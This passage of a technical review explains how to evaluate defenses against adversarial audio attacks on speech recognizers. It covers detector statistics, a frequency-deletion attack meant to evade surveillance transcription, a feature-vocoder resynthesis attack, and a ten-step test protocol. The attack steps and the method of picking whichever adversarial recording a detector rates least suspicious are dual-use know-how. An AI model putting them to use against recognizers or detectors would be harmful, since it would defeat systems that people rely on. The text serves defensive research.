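- Many of the recognizers are old. Dompteur's published results all come from a version of Kaldi trained on 81 hours of speech.
- Some success rates come without the loudness the attack needed. In a 2020 table of five defenses, Abdullah and colleagues found no figure for the attacker's added distortion in any of the papers, including the one on the temporal check.

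Mixup Inference, an image defense, illustrates the problem with randomness. It blends each input with randomly chosen images and averages the classifier's outputs. To test it, its designers made several adversarial examples for each image and averaged the finished perturbations. Averaging weak perturbations rarely produces a strong one, so Tramèr and colleagues recommend averaging the gradients at every step instead. Accuracy was 63% against an attacker who ignored the defense and still about 57% against one who supposedly accounted for it, and this small difference was a warning sign that the second attack was weak.

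Testing an attack on a small number of recordings can't rule out a low success rate. If an attack fails on all 50 recordings, as one did against Dompteur's strictest setting, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 attempts with no successes. Both figures assume that the test recordings resemble the ones an attacker would use, but an attacker can pick whichever recording is easiest to alter.

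An attack's success rate also means little without the loudness of the perturbation. The rate should always be 100% when the perturbation has no limit, so Tramèr and colleagues reported the median distortion for the audio defense instead. If the tester sets a limit, the success rate depends on that limit, as it did for WaveGuard's LPC detector.

### How a high AUC can mislead

The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that no service could use.

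Two detectors can both have an AUC of 0.95 and catch very different shares of attacks. Detector A gives 90% of attacks a higher score than any ordinary recording and scores the other 10% no differently from ordinary recordings. Detector B gives every attack a high score but gives equally high scores to 10% of ordinary recordings. If the service tolerates false alarms on 1% of ordinary recordings, A catches about 90% of attacks and B catches only 10%.

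Attacks are also much rarer in real use than in test sets, where they often make up half of the recordings. Suppose one recording in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million recordings, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary recordings, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct.

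For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000. Showing that a detector achieves this would take about 30,000 ordinary recordings with no false alarms. With 100 recordings and no false alarms, a tester can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3%.

False alarms matter less when they cause little inconvenience. A home assistant could ask the user to repeat a command, for example, but a service that responds by blocking the customer's account needs a far lower false alarm rate.

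The AUC also averages over recordings, but an attacker needs only one that works. An attacker with a copy of the detector can make 20 adversarial recordings, check them privately and send the one it rates least suspicious. If misses are independent, a detector that misses 5% of such recordings would miss at least one of the 20 about 64% of the time.

### Deleting sound instead of adding it

Most tests limit how much the attacker may add to each sample. The attack in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* instead deletes faint parts of the speech. Its designers had in mind a caller who wants to keep a surveillance system from transcribing a conversation and who has no access to that system. The main version works as follows:

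1. A Fourier transform splits the recording into its frequency components.
2. The attacker deletes every component below a chosen intensity and rebuilds the sound.
3. If a recognizer still transcribes the result correctly, the attacker deletes more. If not, the attacker restores some components to improve the sound.
4. The search narrows the threshold by halves and stops after at most 15 queries.

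In tests on single words, this untargeted attack eventually made each of five recognizers get at least 85% of the words wrong. Altering one speech sound can also cause errors in the words that follow. One Google model transcribed "The emperor had a mean temper" as "syempre Hanuman Temple".

The paper also reports high transfer rates between recognizers, but these are estimates. The researchers counted how many recordings had at least as much distortion as attacks on the second recognizer had needed on average, rather than transcribing the recordings with that recognizer.

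The evidence that people can't hear a difference is mixed. In a telephone study with 61 participants, mean transcription accuracy was 0.98 for unaltered speech and 0.90 for altered speech, with a p-value of 0.024. The paper reports no significant difference because its significance level was 0.01. The difference would have been significant at the more common level of 0.05.

The defenses gave very different results:

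- **The temporal check** did little better than chance on 266 altered and 534 ordinary recordings. The researchers had discarded altered recordings that produced no transcript at all. Keeping them would have lowered the AUC further, because two empty transcripts agree perfectly. They used Google's recognizer, whereas the much higher AUC they cite for comparison came from DeepSpeech, so the drop may not be entirely due to the attack.
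- **Adversarial training** made a recognizer of ten keywords less sensitive to the attack, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary speech from 85% to 79% with the mildest deletions in training and 38% with the harshest. The paper calls this test preliminary.
- **DistriBlock** did much better, with an average AUC of about 0.9.

The contrast makes sense because the temporal check tests for a perturbation fitted to the whole clip, and the attack has none. A recognizer may still be uncertain about speech with parts missing, and DistriBlock measures that uncertainty.

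### Rebuilding the speech

The feature-vocoder attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, from June 2026, alters a description of the speech and generates new sound from it. Let E be a self-supervised speech model that turns the recording x into features, and V a vocoder that turns features back into sound. The adversarial recording is

x′ = V(E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖E(x)‖

The attacker adjusts the perturbation δ for 50 steps to make the public Whisper-small model less likely to output the true transcript. Two penalties discourage abrupt changes in the features and extra energy above 6,000 Hz. Attacking each recording takes about ten seconds on one graphics card.

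The table shows word error rates on LibriSpeech, in percent. All attacks were generated using the undefended Whisper-small, without accounting for the defenses. VMI-FGSM is an older waveform attack designed to transfer between models.

| Defense | Clean | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Feature-vocoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 61.1 | 78.8 | 75.4 |
| Adversarial training | 5.7 | 8.7 | 30.3 | 71.3 |
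| Low-pass filter | 6.5 | 16.3 | 42.0 | 68.4 |
| AudioPure | 6.2 | 8.4 | 42.4 | 70.9 |
| WaveGuard's processing | 6.8 | 15.5 | 55.4 | 57.0 |
| Voting ("PVP Vote") | 4.8 | 45.6 | 78.3 | 78.6 |

Adversarial training and AudioPure almost completely stopped PGD but did little against the feature-vocoder attack. Three other versions of adversarial training left error rates of 67% to 71%. But the feature-vocoder attack was barely better than VMI-FGSM against WaveGuard's processing and voting, so those two results are weak evidence about resynthesis in particular.

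Resynthesis alone causes few recognition errors. When the researchers removed the attack's main objective but kept the rest of the process, the error rate was only 6.6%. The attack also worked on other models, though less strongly, with error rates of 53% on the undefended Whisper-large and about 40% on two CTC recognizers.

Ten volunteers judged the altered and original speech indistinguishable in 86% of the pairs, and their transcripts of the altered speech had an error rate of 5.5%. In a small playback test with 100 sentences from three speakers, the recognizer's error rate was 78% on altered speech and 7% on unaltered speech played the same way.

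The results for AudioPure on Chinese speech look wrong and need checking. With this defense in place, the character error rate is 27.7% on clean recordings but only 6.0% under an attack that adds a short adversarial sound at the start, and an attack should not cut the error rate by more than three quarters.

Measuring a perturbation sample by sample is also of limited use for this attack, because a vocoder's output may not line up with the original waveform. The researchers considered matching the attacks by perturbation size meaningless, so they instead required each attack to reach a minimum score on three automatic measures of speech quality.

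### What is different about audio

Abdullah and colleagues offer a way to compare audio defenses by eight properties:

- whether the defense withstands an adaptive attacker
- how much it costs the attacker, in computation or queries and in audible distortion
- whether it relies on a trained model, which the attacker could also fool
- whether it needs extra hardware
- the distance at which it works
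- the kinds of attack it covers
- the kinds of audio it covers, such as ultrasound, noise or clean-sounding speech
- the channels it covers, such as files, telephone lines or loudspeakers

Their claim that a strong defense doesn't rely on a trained model seems too strict. Rounding uses no trained model, and an adaptive attack still defeats it. Their case against adversarial training has held up only in part. They expected it to lower accuracy on ordinary speech, but Guimarães and colleagues' keyword models lost less than two points. They also doubted that it would stop attacks on the signal-processing stages, and the Kenansville results support that doubt.

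Failed attacks are harder to interpret when the model outputs a sequence. The gradient has to pass through many time steps, and beam search has no direct gradient, so the attacker needs a substitute for it. A failed attack on a speech recognizer is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the tester has ruled out these problems as the cause.

The channel that carries the audio affects both attacks and defenses. Attacks are easiest when the attacker submits a file directly, harder when the audio goes through MP3 compression, and harder still when it goes through a telephone line or loudspeaker. A telephone call adds codec compression, interference, uneven delays and lost packets, which can destroy a perturbation but can also cause a detector to flag an ordinary caller. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues knew of no defense against attacks over the telephone.

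When an attack is played aloud, a defender can also check whether the sound comes from a person or a loudspeaker. Four of the five defenses in their table work this way. But one of them was tested at only six centimeters, and no test distance is reported for two others. An attacker can play the sound from farther away, up to about six meters in an average American room.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure audibility, and the size of a waveform change is a poor guide to what people hear. In one set of tests, *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* found that sending speech over a mobile network changed the waveform more than the attack did, with a mean squared error of 0.0181 compared with 0.0067. The paper calls this difference an order of magnitude, but it is less than a factor of three.

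Telephone quality scores were built to detect faults such as jitter and lost packets, not adversarial perturbations. Listening tests are better, but Abdullah and colleagues note that existing ones don't account for many factors that affect the result, including the listener's age, first language, hearing range and equipment, and the noise in the room. They suggest building a measure from models of hearing, for example by calculating how far a tone stands out from surrounding noise.

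### A test protocol

A test that avoids these faults could go in this order:

1. **State the claim.** Specify the attacker's goal, knowledge, channel and number of queries, and what counts as success. Then fix every detail of the defense and publish the code, so that the attack has a stable target.
2. **Measure the cost on ordinary speech.** Include noisy rooms, telephone calls, different accents and at least one current recognizer. For a detector, choose the threshold on separate recordings and report the false alarm rate at that threshold, with its uncertainty, as well as the AUC.
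3. **Run non-adaptive attacks as a basic check.** Include attacks that succeed by a wide margin as well as minimal ones. A defense that fails here needs no further testing. Tramèr and colleagues recommend putting these results in an appendix.
4. **Build the simplest adaptive attack.** Send the gradient through the whole defense, using exact gradients where they exist. Approximate only the steps that need it, and average gradients over fresh random draws if the defense is random. Against a detector, require the recording to pass the actual threshold, which may be easier than making two transcripts match exactly.
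5. **Check that the attack works.** Remove the loudness limit and confirm that it reaches 100%. If it doesn't, fix the attack before drawing any conclusion about the defense. Then increase the steps, restarts and random draws, and vary the step size, until the results stop changing.
6. **Try a different kind of attack.** Add a black-box search and examples transferred from another model. If either beats the white-box attack, the gradients are probably masked. For a fine-tuned recognizer, start from its public base model, because untargeted attacks often transfer between the two, as Abdullah and colleagues had already suspected in 2020.
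7. **Report the loudness.** Attack the same recordings with and without the defense, and plot the success rate against the perturbation's level. Give the median level needed for success, and count failures instead of dropping them from the average. Play the results to people who have not heard the originals, and ask both whether anything sounds wrong and what words they hear.
8. **Leave the assumed threat model.** Delete faint components, resynthesize the speech, and play the audio through a loudspeaker and over a telephone line. For speaker verification, add cloned voices. A defense need not stop all of these attacks, but its users should know which ones it misses.
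9. **Use enough recordings.** Choose the number from the claim, for example at least 300 to rule out a success rate above 1%, and more if any attempts succeed. If the full attack is too slow for that many, run it on a random subset and report the wider uncertainty.
10. **Invite outsiders to break it.** Release the trained models, the attack code and the adversarial recordings. Without the attack code, outsiders can only guess why an attack failed, as happened with the temporal check.
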